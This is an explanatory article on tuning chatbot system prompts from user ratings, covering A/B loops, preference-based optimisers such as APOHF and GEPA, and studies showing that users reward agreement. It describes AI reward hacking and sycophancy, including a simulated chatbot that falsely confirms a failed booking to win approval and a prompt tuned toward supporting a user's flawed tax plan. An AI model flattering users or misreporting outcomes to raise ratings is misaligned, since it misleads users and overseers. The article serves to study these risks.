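# Tuning LLM prompts on user ratings: random error, biased approval and drift towards sycophancy

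## How a prompt is tuned on user ratings

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given all the text so far. The developer of a chatbot built on an LLM usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and the model uses them as part of its input for each answer. At first developers wrote and revised system prompts by hand. Some now leave part of this work to a prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites the prompt to raise a score, usually with the help of a language model. The score may be based on users' thumbs-up clicks, their choices between two answers, or whether they return the next day.

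### What a system prompt does

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how input text turns into output text. A system prompt changes the model's output by changing its input, without altering the weights. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the system prompt for its chatbot, Claude. The prompt opens every conversation in the web, desktop and mobile apps, supplies current information such as product names, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic updates it periodically.

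The same prompt precedes every conversation, so a small edit reaches all users at once, and its effect can be large. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured this effect for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They put eight widely used models through conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement, changing only the system prompt between runs. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another's answers, scored the transcripts. Under an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed in 27.4% of the sycophancy scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Under a prompt that put accuracy first, the rates fell to 3.1% and 7.4%. But in a separate set of scenarios about users' feelings, the accuracy-first prompt raised Gemini's rate of cold or dismissive replies from 5.5%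 to 41.8%.

A few lines in a prompt can also have the opposite effect. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting hateful replies. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to three lines of instructions, one of which contained the words "keep it engaging". The lines had led Grok to reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update had brought outdated instructions back into use. The episode therefore shows that a few lines can change a chatbot's behaviour, but it is not evidence about tuning on ratings.

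Users cannot see such edits. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that people may mistake a behaviour chosen in the system prompt for a fixed trait of the model.

### The tuning loop

In an invented example, a firm runs a tax-advice assistant whose system prompt has a dozen lines on tone, sources and when to recommend an accountant. Users can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The firm deploys the prompt for two weeks, collects the ratings, and feeds a sample of rated conversations to a prompt optimiser. Many of the thumbs-down ratings are for answers that warned a user against a planned deduction. The optimiser proposes three rewrites of the prompt, one of which adds the line "be supportive of the user's plan".

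Next the firm runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns incoming users to the old prompt or one of the rewrites and compares approval rates, the share of rated answers that receive a thumbs-up. The old prompt scores 70% and the supportive one 74%, the best of the four. Nobody at the firm asked for flattery, and the new line looks like ordinary politeness. The firm keeps the supportive prompt as the starting point for the next round, although the test does not measure whether the tax advice got better or worse.

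Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a loop of this kind on real users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. In each of eight rounds, they deployed the current best prompt, had a group of LLM agents analyse the resulting conversations and write revisions, and tested one to three clinically reviewed candidates against the current prompt for about 48 hours. They first removed any candidate that did worse on offline checks for safety or sycophancy. Such a check is a gate, a test that a new prompt must pass before release whatever its score. Of the remaining candidates, the one with the largest gain over the current prompt replaced it. If none showed a gain, the current prompt stayed. They measured gains by next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, and used ratings only as a secondary measure.

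Cloud companies now sell the loop as a product. Amazon's cloud division made prompt recommendations and live A/B tests generally available in June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026). AWS's *How it works* describes the same cycle of generating a new prompt from records of past sessions, splitting live traffic between the old and new prompts, sending all traffic to the winner, and starting again from there. Which steps are automated varies. Kiro's *Continuous Prompt Evaluation* reports that the team behind Kiro, an AI coding tool, writes its candidate prompts by hand and, in one deployment, screened 27 changes on groups of internal developers.

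Most of these systems have an intermediate step between the user's click and the score. AWS's service optimises for an automatic evaluator that the customer picks. Kiro's team has an LLM judge look for explicit complaints and abandoned tasks. Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* describes adjusting LLM judges to match a small set of human labels, then tuning a chat agent's system prompt on the judges' scores. The tax firm is a simplified case because it maximises raw approval. Intermediate steps can filter out some of the problems with ratings, but they can also pass them on, since a judge fitted to human labels picks up any bias in those labels.

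### Three forms of feedback

The simplest signal is a rating of a single answer. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* took a prompt and sample answers that people had marked "Good" or "Bad", ideally with a written critique, and returned a revised prompt. OpenAI advised developers to review the result by hand, since a new prompt could do worse on particular inputs. It scheduled the tool's shutdown for 30 November 2026. To use ratings of answers to evaluate a prompt, developers have to trace each rating back to the prompt that produced the answer. AWS lists failing to do this as a common mistake among teams that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes software that does the tracing automatically, for settings where people comment on only a few outputs.

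Alternatively, the developer shows a user two answers, generated under two different prompts, and asks which is better. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, built an optimiser that needs nothing else. They assume that each prompt x has a hidden score u(x), and that the chance of a user preferring the answer from prompt 1 over the answer from prompt 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x₁) − u(x₂)))

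Two prompts with equal u each win half the time, and a prompt whose u is one unit higher wins about 73% of the time. The optimiser never observes u, so it estimates u from wins and losses. It chooses the next pair to show partly because their estimated u is high and partly because those estimates are still uncertain.

The third kind of signal is coarser, a single aggregate number for a whole prompt. It may be an overall satisfaction score or a behavioural metric, which is computed from what users do rather than from their ratings, such as next-day retention. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) studies this case at Meta. The scores show which prompt did better, but not which conversations went well or why. Producing each number often takes a large A/B test, so the paper's experiments allow just 30 prompt evaluations per run.

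Developers accept such limited information because ordinary chatbot use rarely provides anything better. A user who asks whether to lease or buy a van cannot supply an answer key like that of a maths benchmark. Lin, Dai and colleagues argue that a second language model is also unlikely to judge accurately whether an answer suits the user's intended task. However, the service can record clicks and return visits as people use it. One reason Zhu and colleagues give for tuning Ash on retention rather than clinical questionnaires is that the system logs retention automatically, whereas questionnaires burden users and miss those who drop out.

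Both optimisers were tested on accuracy, so flattery could not raise a prompt's score as it might with real users. In their instruction-writing experiments, Lin, Dai and colleagues simulated the users and used each prompt's accuracy on questions with known answers as its hidden score. The Meta group used benchmark accuracy in place of satisfaction or retention. These experiments show that an optimiser can find a high-scoring prompt from sparse feedback, but not whether a high score from real users means a good prompt.

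### How tuning a prompt differs from training weights

The same kinds of feedback can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's preferences between answers to adjust the model's weights. Much of the evidence on ratings and sycophancy comes from systems trained this way, including the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Tuning a prompt is a smaller intervention. The optimiser adds, deletes or rewords a limited number of instructions and examples, which is why Zhu and colleagues describe the search as having few effective degrees of freedom. The result is ordinary text, so a reviewer can read what changed and a developer can restore the previous version within minutes. Prompt tuning also takes less computation. In Biddulph and Carroll (2026), *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, reinforcement learning needed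 roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as a prompt optimiser did on the same tasks. However, training the weights can change behaviour more. It can make a behaviour common that the original model almost never showed, whereas a prompt mostly draws on what the model can already do.

Limited capacity gives less protection than one might hope. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small change is enough when the unwanted behaviour is already close to the model's usual output. Flattery is close to it, since even the least sycophantic of the eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested failed in 26.2% of scenarios under the ordinary prompt. A line about being supportive could therefore strengthen a tendency the model already has.

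Readable text is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because reading an instruction does not reveal all of its effects. Kiro's team found that the same prompt changes cut behavioural faults by 32% with one model and by 4% with a newer one, partly because the newer model had fewer faults to remove. The newer model also followed some instructions more literally. Findings from weight training can therefore show which way user ratings push a prompt, but are much less useful for predicting how far.

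For many developers, the prompt is becoming the main thing they can adjust. OpenAI had a self-serve fine-tuning service that let customers train the weights of its models on their own data, but it stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026. It will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Developers who run open-weight models can still train them.

### Where the score and the goal come apart

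Whatever form the feedback takes, the optimiser looks for prompts that raise a measured number, called the proxy score. The developer wants true quality, which means accurate answers that benefit the user, along with anything else the service is for. True quality is an idealisation that a developer can only approximate with better and more expensive measurements, such as expert review of a sample of answers.

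Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy score while lowering true quality. Wahi gives the warning sign in symbols. Let Ĵ be the average proxy score under a given prompt and J the average true quality. An update is suspect when

Ĵ(new) > Ĵ(old) and J(new) < J(old)

Suppose the tax firm pays accountants to check a sample of answers, and they find 90% correct under the old prompt and 82% under the supportive one. Approval rose by four points and correctness fell by eight, so the update meets both conditions. This can happen without any person or program intending it, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. Sycophancy is a frequent result, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes it as a major form of reward hacking. The two terms differ, though, because a model can flatter users when no score rewards it, and an optimiser can exploit a score in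 other ways, such as padding answers when the judge scores longer ones higher.

The proxy score can be misleading because of random error or systematic error. Random error comes from chance differences in which users clicked, what mood they were in, and which of many possible answers the model generated. It averages out over many ratings. If the true approval rate is p and the firm collects n independent ratings, the typical error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 70%, that is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 ratings and about 0.46 with 10,000. With 100 ratings per prompt, the supportive prompt's four-point lead could easily be chance.

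Systematic error is a lasting gap between what users reward and what the developer wants, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it. The gap is harmless if it is the same for every answer, since Wahi notes that a score which is too generous by the same amount everywhere still ranks the candidates correctly. If users gave every tax answer five points too many, the best prompt would still win. The error does harm when it favours some answers over others, for example if users click thumbs-up on welcome news whether or not it is true. The line "be supportive of the user's plan" then leads because of the error, and a larger test makes the firm more confident in the wrong prompt.

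## What a thumbs-up measures

A user asks the tax assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a van. It answers correctly, but a little curtly, that she can deduct only the share of the cost that covers work use. Her thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines her reactions to the answer's correctness, length and tone with her mood and how the answer affects her, all in a single yes or no. The answer may have saved her an hour of reading, or she may resent it because she had hoped to deduct the full cost.

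Of these ingredients, researchers have studied agreement with the user most closely. Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in language models in *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations* (2022), and Sharma and colleagues followed with *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023). *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites both papers as evidence that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs and that RLHF may contribute. It also takes from the 2023 paper the possible explanation that people may give positive feedback to answers that support their own biases.

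### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, each participant imagined being one of the people in a dispute from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed that person, but participants did not know this. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

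The table shows the difference in scores between people who got the agreeing version and people who got the disagreeing one, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Written reply, tone varied (804 people) | Written reply, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
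| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief of having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the agreeing version higher in every experiment, including the two where it contradicted the forum's verdict. Reading it also left them more confident and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

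In the live chat, both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and differed only in their system prompts. According to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one prompt told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to treat them as the opposite. A prompt optimiser can make the same kind of edit.

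The two experiments with written replies also help to separate the effect of agreement from other influences on ratings. In one, half the replies had a warm, personal style and half a machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to rated quality or to the likelihood of returning, so a friendly tone does not explain the preference for agreement. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The same text scored 0.64 points higher for quality when people believed that a human wrote it. Ratings therefore depend partly on who people think wrote the answer.

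These experiments are limited as predictors of ratings in ordinary use because they compared flattery with disapproval. People who dislike being told they are in the wrong might still be happy with a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and they found that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous disputes for the live chat, so some participants who preferred the agreeing chatbot may well have been in the right.

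The same caution applies to *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, which reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged their views, and chose to talk to them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. The first experiment (1,083 participants) covered gun control, and the second (1,019) covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third (1,183) used two versions of each type of chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that only validated or disagreed. Validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation, while one-sided facts accounted for the shift in their opinions. What makes a sycophantic answer pleasant can therefore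 be separate from the information it contains.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, supply the missing neutral comparison. Their neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second call to the model stripped out any leftover validation. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one, then rated the support they had received. The researchers report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

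- esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of strengths: d = 0.73
- emotional support: d = 0.54
- certainty about what to do: d = 0.39
- informational support, meaning practical advice and new perspectives: d = 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.73 for feeling supported means that a random user of the sycophantic chatbot gives a higher score than a random user of the neutral one about 70% of the time. For how much users thought they had learned, d was 0.07, which makes the figure 52%, close to chance.

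A vaguer question doesn't capture this distinction. In a longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or held 12 conversations with one over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did. People apparently use "helpful" to mean feeling understood as well as getting useful advice, and a thumbs-up is even less specific.

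### Users who notice flattery or turn it down

Many people do not share this preference. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance, while 45.4% chose one of the others. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

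Many people therefore want something other than flattery, at least when they can compare answers. But a user of a deployed chatbot normally sees only one answer, with no neutral version beside it. If a firm ships the single prompt that wins the most votes, the 45% who didn't vote for the sycophantic prompt will get it too.

People who notice that a chatbot agrees with them don't necessarily discount its agreement. At the end of the three-week experiment, participants could tell whether their chatbot had validated or challenged them. But in the political experiments of Rathje and colleagues, people saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the agreeing chatbot as for the disagreeing one. A user who thinks she is right will take agreement for accuracy,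 and can then give a thumbs-up in good faith, meaning to reward honesty.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might shift once users recognise the sycophancy, as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere, though this remains a hypothesis. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

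### Why users often cannot reward accuracy

Even users who want only the truth will often struggle to grade an answer, because people tend to ask a chatbot about things they do not know. The van owner can judge whether the reply was clear and addressed her question, but she would need the knowledge she was asking for to judge whether it was correct.

Sometimes the user also cannot see what the system did. Williams and colleagues built a simulated example in which a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's message. The simulated user tends to give negative feedback if the message mentions the error, but gives positive feedback if it falsely confirms the booking. The users were language models, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would react this way. Still, even a perfectly reasonable person would thank an assistant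 for a booking she believes it has made. As chatbots do more work out of sight, more of their ratings will have this problem.

Users also usually rate an answer within seconds or minutes, while the consequences of advice may take months to appear. If the tax assistant approves an invalid deduction, the user learns of it when the tax office writes to her, after her thumbs-up is already in the data. The three-week experiment found a milder effect that ratings of single answers would have missed. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, but they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions over the period than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

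Real thumbs data partly fit this account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings from Claude users and found that conversations with "disempowerment potential", a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions, received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When distortion had actually occurred, the share was still above average if it affected the user's picture of reality, but well below average if it affected their value judgements or actions.

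One plausible explanation is that people who have acted on bad advice can see how it turned out and mark it down, whereas people with a false belief don't know it is false. The data cannot establish this because they are correlations among users who chose to rate, but they do suggest that users can mark down harmful responses once they see the harm.

### Timing and type of task in Meta's chat service

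*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what drives clicks in a live product. It describes 15 successive versions of a Meta language model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model's weights and aimed for engagement, not accuracy. A thumbs-up here is an emoji reaction in a social chat, which people may use more to acknowledge a message than to rate it. The paper's observations about when people click still matter for anyone who tunes a prompt on clicks.

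The team trained small models to predict what a user would do after a given reply. The candidate signals were continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing explicit feedback. Predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation looked promising at first because, in a small study, both correlated strongly with the team's main reward model, which it had trained on comparisons by paid annotators. On closer inspection, the team found four problems.

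Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question early on, and rated only the concrete answer at the end. The predictor therefore favoured long replies over questions. In the tax example, asking "Do you also use the van privately?" may make the final answer correct, but the question itself gets no thumbs-up.

Clicks also clustered at the end of conversations, where people thank each other and say good night. The predictor came to associate flattery and pleasantries with approval. Nie and colleagues liken this to the sycophancy problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

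The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could score well by recognising the type of task, without assessing the reply. For prompt tuning, comparing approval rates from month to month is therefore risky, since the mix of tasks may have changed. A randomised A/B test starts both groups with a similar mix, although a new prompt could still change what people use the chatbot for.

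Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages. A user who is already satisfied is likely to react well to the next reply whatever its quality, so the reply gets credit for the conversation before it.

The team concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Results from its twelfth version, V12, supported that conclusion. The reward model scored V12's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, far more than usual, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. In a seven-day A/B test, the measure of how regularly people used the service rose by only 0.05%, and the measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to score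 well on the reward model in ways that did not carry over to real users. They do not isolate how much the click signals contributed, so V12 is evidence against optimising hard for any learned score, and weaker evidence against using thumbs in particular.

The team then gave the click signals a smaller role. The system generates several candidate replies to a user message, ranks them and keeps the best as a training example. The ranking still relies mainly on the annotators' comparisons, with predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation as additional scores. The team also treats it as a warning if the reward model prefers a new version more than 65% of the time.

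Annotators' judgements can also be biased and noisy. The team discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score those features instead of quality. Individual judgements were too noisy to show that training had improved one of the team's reward models. Measured against the choice of one randomly picked annotator per item, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. Against choices on which three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

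### What chat logs reveal

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show why the user chose it. Chat logs show more about the reasons, because users often react in their next message by praising the answer, correcting it or rephrasing their question. Researchers have used these reactions to study how closely user feedback tracks answer quality.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS, from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, from a service that gave free access to OpenAI's models for everyday tasks. Praise was rare in both, and its meaning depended on the setting. It tended to follow well-written, demanding requests in WildChat, which is consistent with users praising good work, but poor requests in LMSYS. Many of those poor requests were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users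 offered praise to encourage it.

Complaints looked more trustworthy. Few could have been about refusals, which made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Liu and colleagues conclude that most negative feedback follows an unsatisfying answer. However, *WildReward* (2026), which analysed 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, found some users complaining about refusals that were correct.

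The two studies differ on how common feedback is. *WildReward* classed about 82% of follow-ups as neutral and 17% as negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. They probably found more because they counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, while *WildReward* treated follow-up questions as neutral. A developer who mines logs for complaints also has to decide whether to count such messages, and the decision can change the apparent failure rate severalfold.

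Training on such feedback does not always improve a model. Liu and colleagues first trained small models towards answers that users had praised and away from answers that users had complained about, which is close to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B did not improve on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, and its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a harder set drawn from real use. Mistral-7B improved on some of the tests.

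They then had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer using the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench after this training, against 6.38 when it was trained on answers the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaint. On WildBench, training on the rewrites gave the lower score, 23.4 against 28.0. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the actual instructions less closely.

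Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that results like these underrate users because of how researchers score the outcome. They took 1,000 real complaints and asked a large and a small model to improve each criticised answer, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. In another experiment, they planted errors in good answers so that they knew what a correct repair looked like. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

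Next they took the cases where only the version written with the feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an LLM judge which version was better. On real complaints, the judge picked the repaired answer in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Otherwise it declared a tie or preferred the answer that still had the fault. A model seems to judge less accurately when it can't fix the problem on its own. When the large model was the judge, it was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair the answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the user's help.

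This matters for prompt tuning because several of the commercial systems place an LLM judge between the user and the score. The score may then leave out information that the user had and the model lacked.

The evidence for this argument is solid for planted errors but weaker for real complaints. There, "fixed" means that the new answer did what the user asked, and the automatic check for this agreed only weakly with human reviewers. Liu and colleagues also compared answers that took the complaint into account with fresh answers. The answers that used the complaint won 19% of the time when the automatic scorer was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. Leaving out the complaint therefore explains much of the poor result, but including it still showed no overall advantage, so an answer can fix the fault the user named without being better as a whole.

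Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to filter their material, and their filter classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That detail is useful for the rest of the conversation, but a system prompt that included this preference would lead the model to give everyone vegan recipes.

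### When a rating is informative

Users are the best judges of what they meant. They can often tell better than an LLM judge whether an answer missed the question, left out something they asked for or came in the wrong language. Meta's chatbot, for example, tended to answer Hindi messages in English. Any of those users could have pointed out the fault, but the reward model was biased towards the English replies. A thumbs-down for this kind of failure is good evidence, as is one from a user who ran the code and saw it crash.

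Ratings deserve much less weight as evidence that an answer is true or its advice is wise, unless the user can check it or has already seen the result. Agreement, confidence and a pleasant ending can influence ratings most when users are judging truth or wisdom. A thumbs-up is particularly hard to interpret here because a correct answer and a mistake the user is glad to hear can look identical to them.

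The tax firm might receive one thumbs-down from a user whose answer covered the wrong tax year and another from a user who was correctly told that she could not deduct her holiday. Both lower the approval rate equally. Someone who reads the two conversations can quickly see that only the first calls for a change to the prompt.

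## How optimisers turn ratings into a new prompt

A prompt optimiser produces candidate prompts, usually by having a language model write them, and uses feedback to decide which ones to keep. It has to judge from that feedback alone which complaints call for a change. Published methods differ mostly in how much of the underlying conversations they use. Some work from one number per prompt, some record only which of two answers won, and some pass whole transcripts to a language model.

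### Choices between two answers

Lin, Dai and colleagues call their optimiser APOHF, short for automated prompt optimisation with human feedback. The user supplies a first prompt or a few example inputs and outputs, and ChatGPT turns these into a pool of candidate prompts. The user then only compares pairs of answers, picking the better one each time. APOHF returns the prompt it predicts the user likes best among those it has tried.

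APOHF learns from these choices through the preference model described earlier, P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(u(x₁) − u(x₂)), where u is a prompt's hidden score and σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−z). Each round has four steps:

1. A small neural network, the score predictor, estimates u for every prompt in the pool. It reads each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices the user has already made.
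2. APOHF picks the prompt with the highest predicted score. This is the greedy choice.
3. To find an opponent, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score and picks the highest total, called the upper confidence bound. The bonus is larger for prompts that differ from the greedy choice and from those it has already compared.
4. The user compares the two answers, and the result joins the training data.

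Suppose prompt A has a predicted score of 2.0 and is the greedy choice. Prompt B has 1.8 with a bonus of 0.1, and prompt C has 1.5 with a bonus of 0.6. APOHF compares A with C, whose total is 2.1, because C could still be the best of the three. When Lin, Dai and colleagues removed the bonus, the optimiser found worse prompts.

In one task used to test APOHF, the right answer was the larger of two animals. The best instruction at the start was to pick the second animal in each pair, which scored 0.30. After 120 comparisons, APOHF found an instruction to choose the larger animal, which scored 1.00.

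The method relies on each prompt having one fixed score and on users' choices varying randomly around what the scores predict. The formula doesn't specify what the score u consists of. Suppose it is the sum of the answers' quality, q, and a bonus, b, that users give for agreement. The first prompt's chance of winning is then σ((q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂)), and comparisons measure only the combined effect. If the tax firm's supportive prompt is 0.5 worse in quality but gets 0.8 more for agreement, users prefer its answers about 57% of the time. With enough votes, APOHF would correctly identify the supportive prompt as the higher-scoring one.

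Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) deals with votes that arrive late. If the optimiser ignores missing votes, those that arrive quickly count for too much, so the method gives more weight to votes that had a low chance of arriving in time. This corrects for the delay, but not for people's reasons for voting as they do. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) keeps the same preference model and allows the labeller to be a "human or simulator".

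*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) drops the single hidden score and replaces the user with an LLM judge. The optimiser counts wins separately for every pair of prompts, which allows for cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It ranks prompts by how many others they beat. It chooses the next pair by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible win rate at random for each pair, given the results so far, and acts as if the draw were true. The draws vary widely after three wins in four but stay close to 75% after 300 wins in 400, so uncertain pairs get more comparisons. At intervals, a language model writes a variation of the leading prompt and adds it to the pool.

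Because their tasks had known answers, Wu and colleagues could check how the judge's mistakes affected which prompt came out on top. They gave the optimiser 20 prompts per task. With an error-free judge, the best prompt was in the lead by round 4. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the leading prompt on a task about geometric shapes was only the sixth to eighth best throughout. When two prompts gave different answers on that task, the judge picked the right one only slightly more often than chance. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely solved the problem. Purely random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, so a leader that never improves suggests that the judge repeats its mistakes. However, even if its mistakes were random, a judge so close to chance would need a great many comparisons to find the best prompt.

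### Scored conversations

A vote between two answers gives an optimiser very little information. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), an optimiser by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), instead has a language model read a record of what happened in its runs. GEPA needs a starting prompt, a set of example tasks, a function that scores any answer, and a limit on the number of runs. It sets aside some of the examples for comparing prompts and learns from the rest.

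In each round, GEPA takes a prompt from its candidate pool and runs it on a small batch of examples. It gives a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written remarks from the scoring function. The model works out which instructions led to good or bad results and writes a revised prompt, a step that Agrawal and colleagues call reflection. If the revision gets a higher average score on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the comparison examples and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison examples.

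Reflection can turn individual cases into general rules. For a question-answering system that searches twice, the starting prompt was a one-line instruction to produce a search query. GEPA's version was a page long. It included the rule that if the first search returns the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

GEPA does not always revise the prompt with the best average. It looks for prompts that are the best on at least one comparison example, and picks among them in proportion to how many examples each one leads. In this invented case, three prompts have scores on three tax conversations:

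| Prompt | Van | Home office | Holiday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

Prompt C isn't the best on any conversation, so GEPA drops it. GEPA then revises A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, which preserves whatever B does well in the holiday conversation. This method is called Pareto sampling, after the economic idea of options that no alternative beats on every count. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Pareto sampling raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the current best prompt.

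Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on six benchmarks. GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,000 runs per benchmark, and reinforcement learning used 24,000.

The same search works for any score, including one that rewards wrong answers. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lowered accuracy on competition mathematics while still stating the task correctly. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey and dolphins, and it cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini from 76% to 10%.

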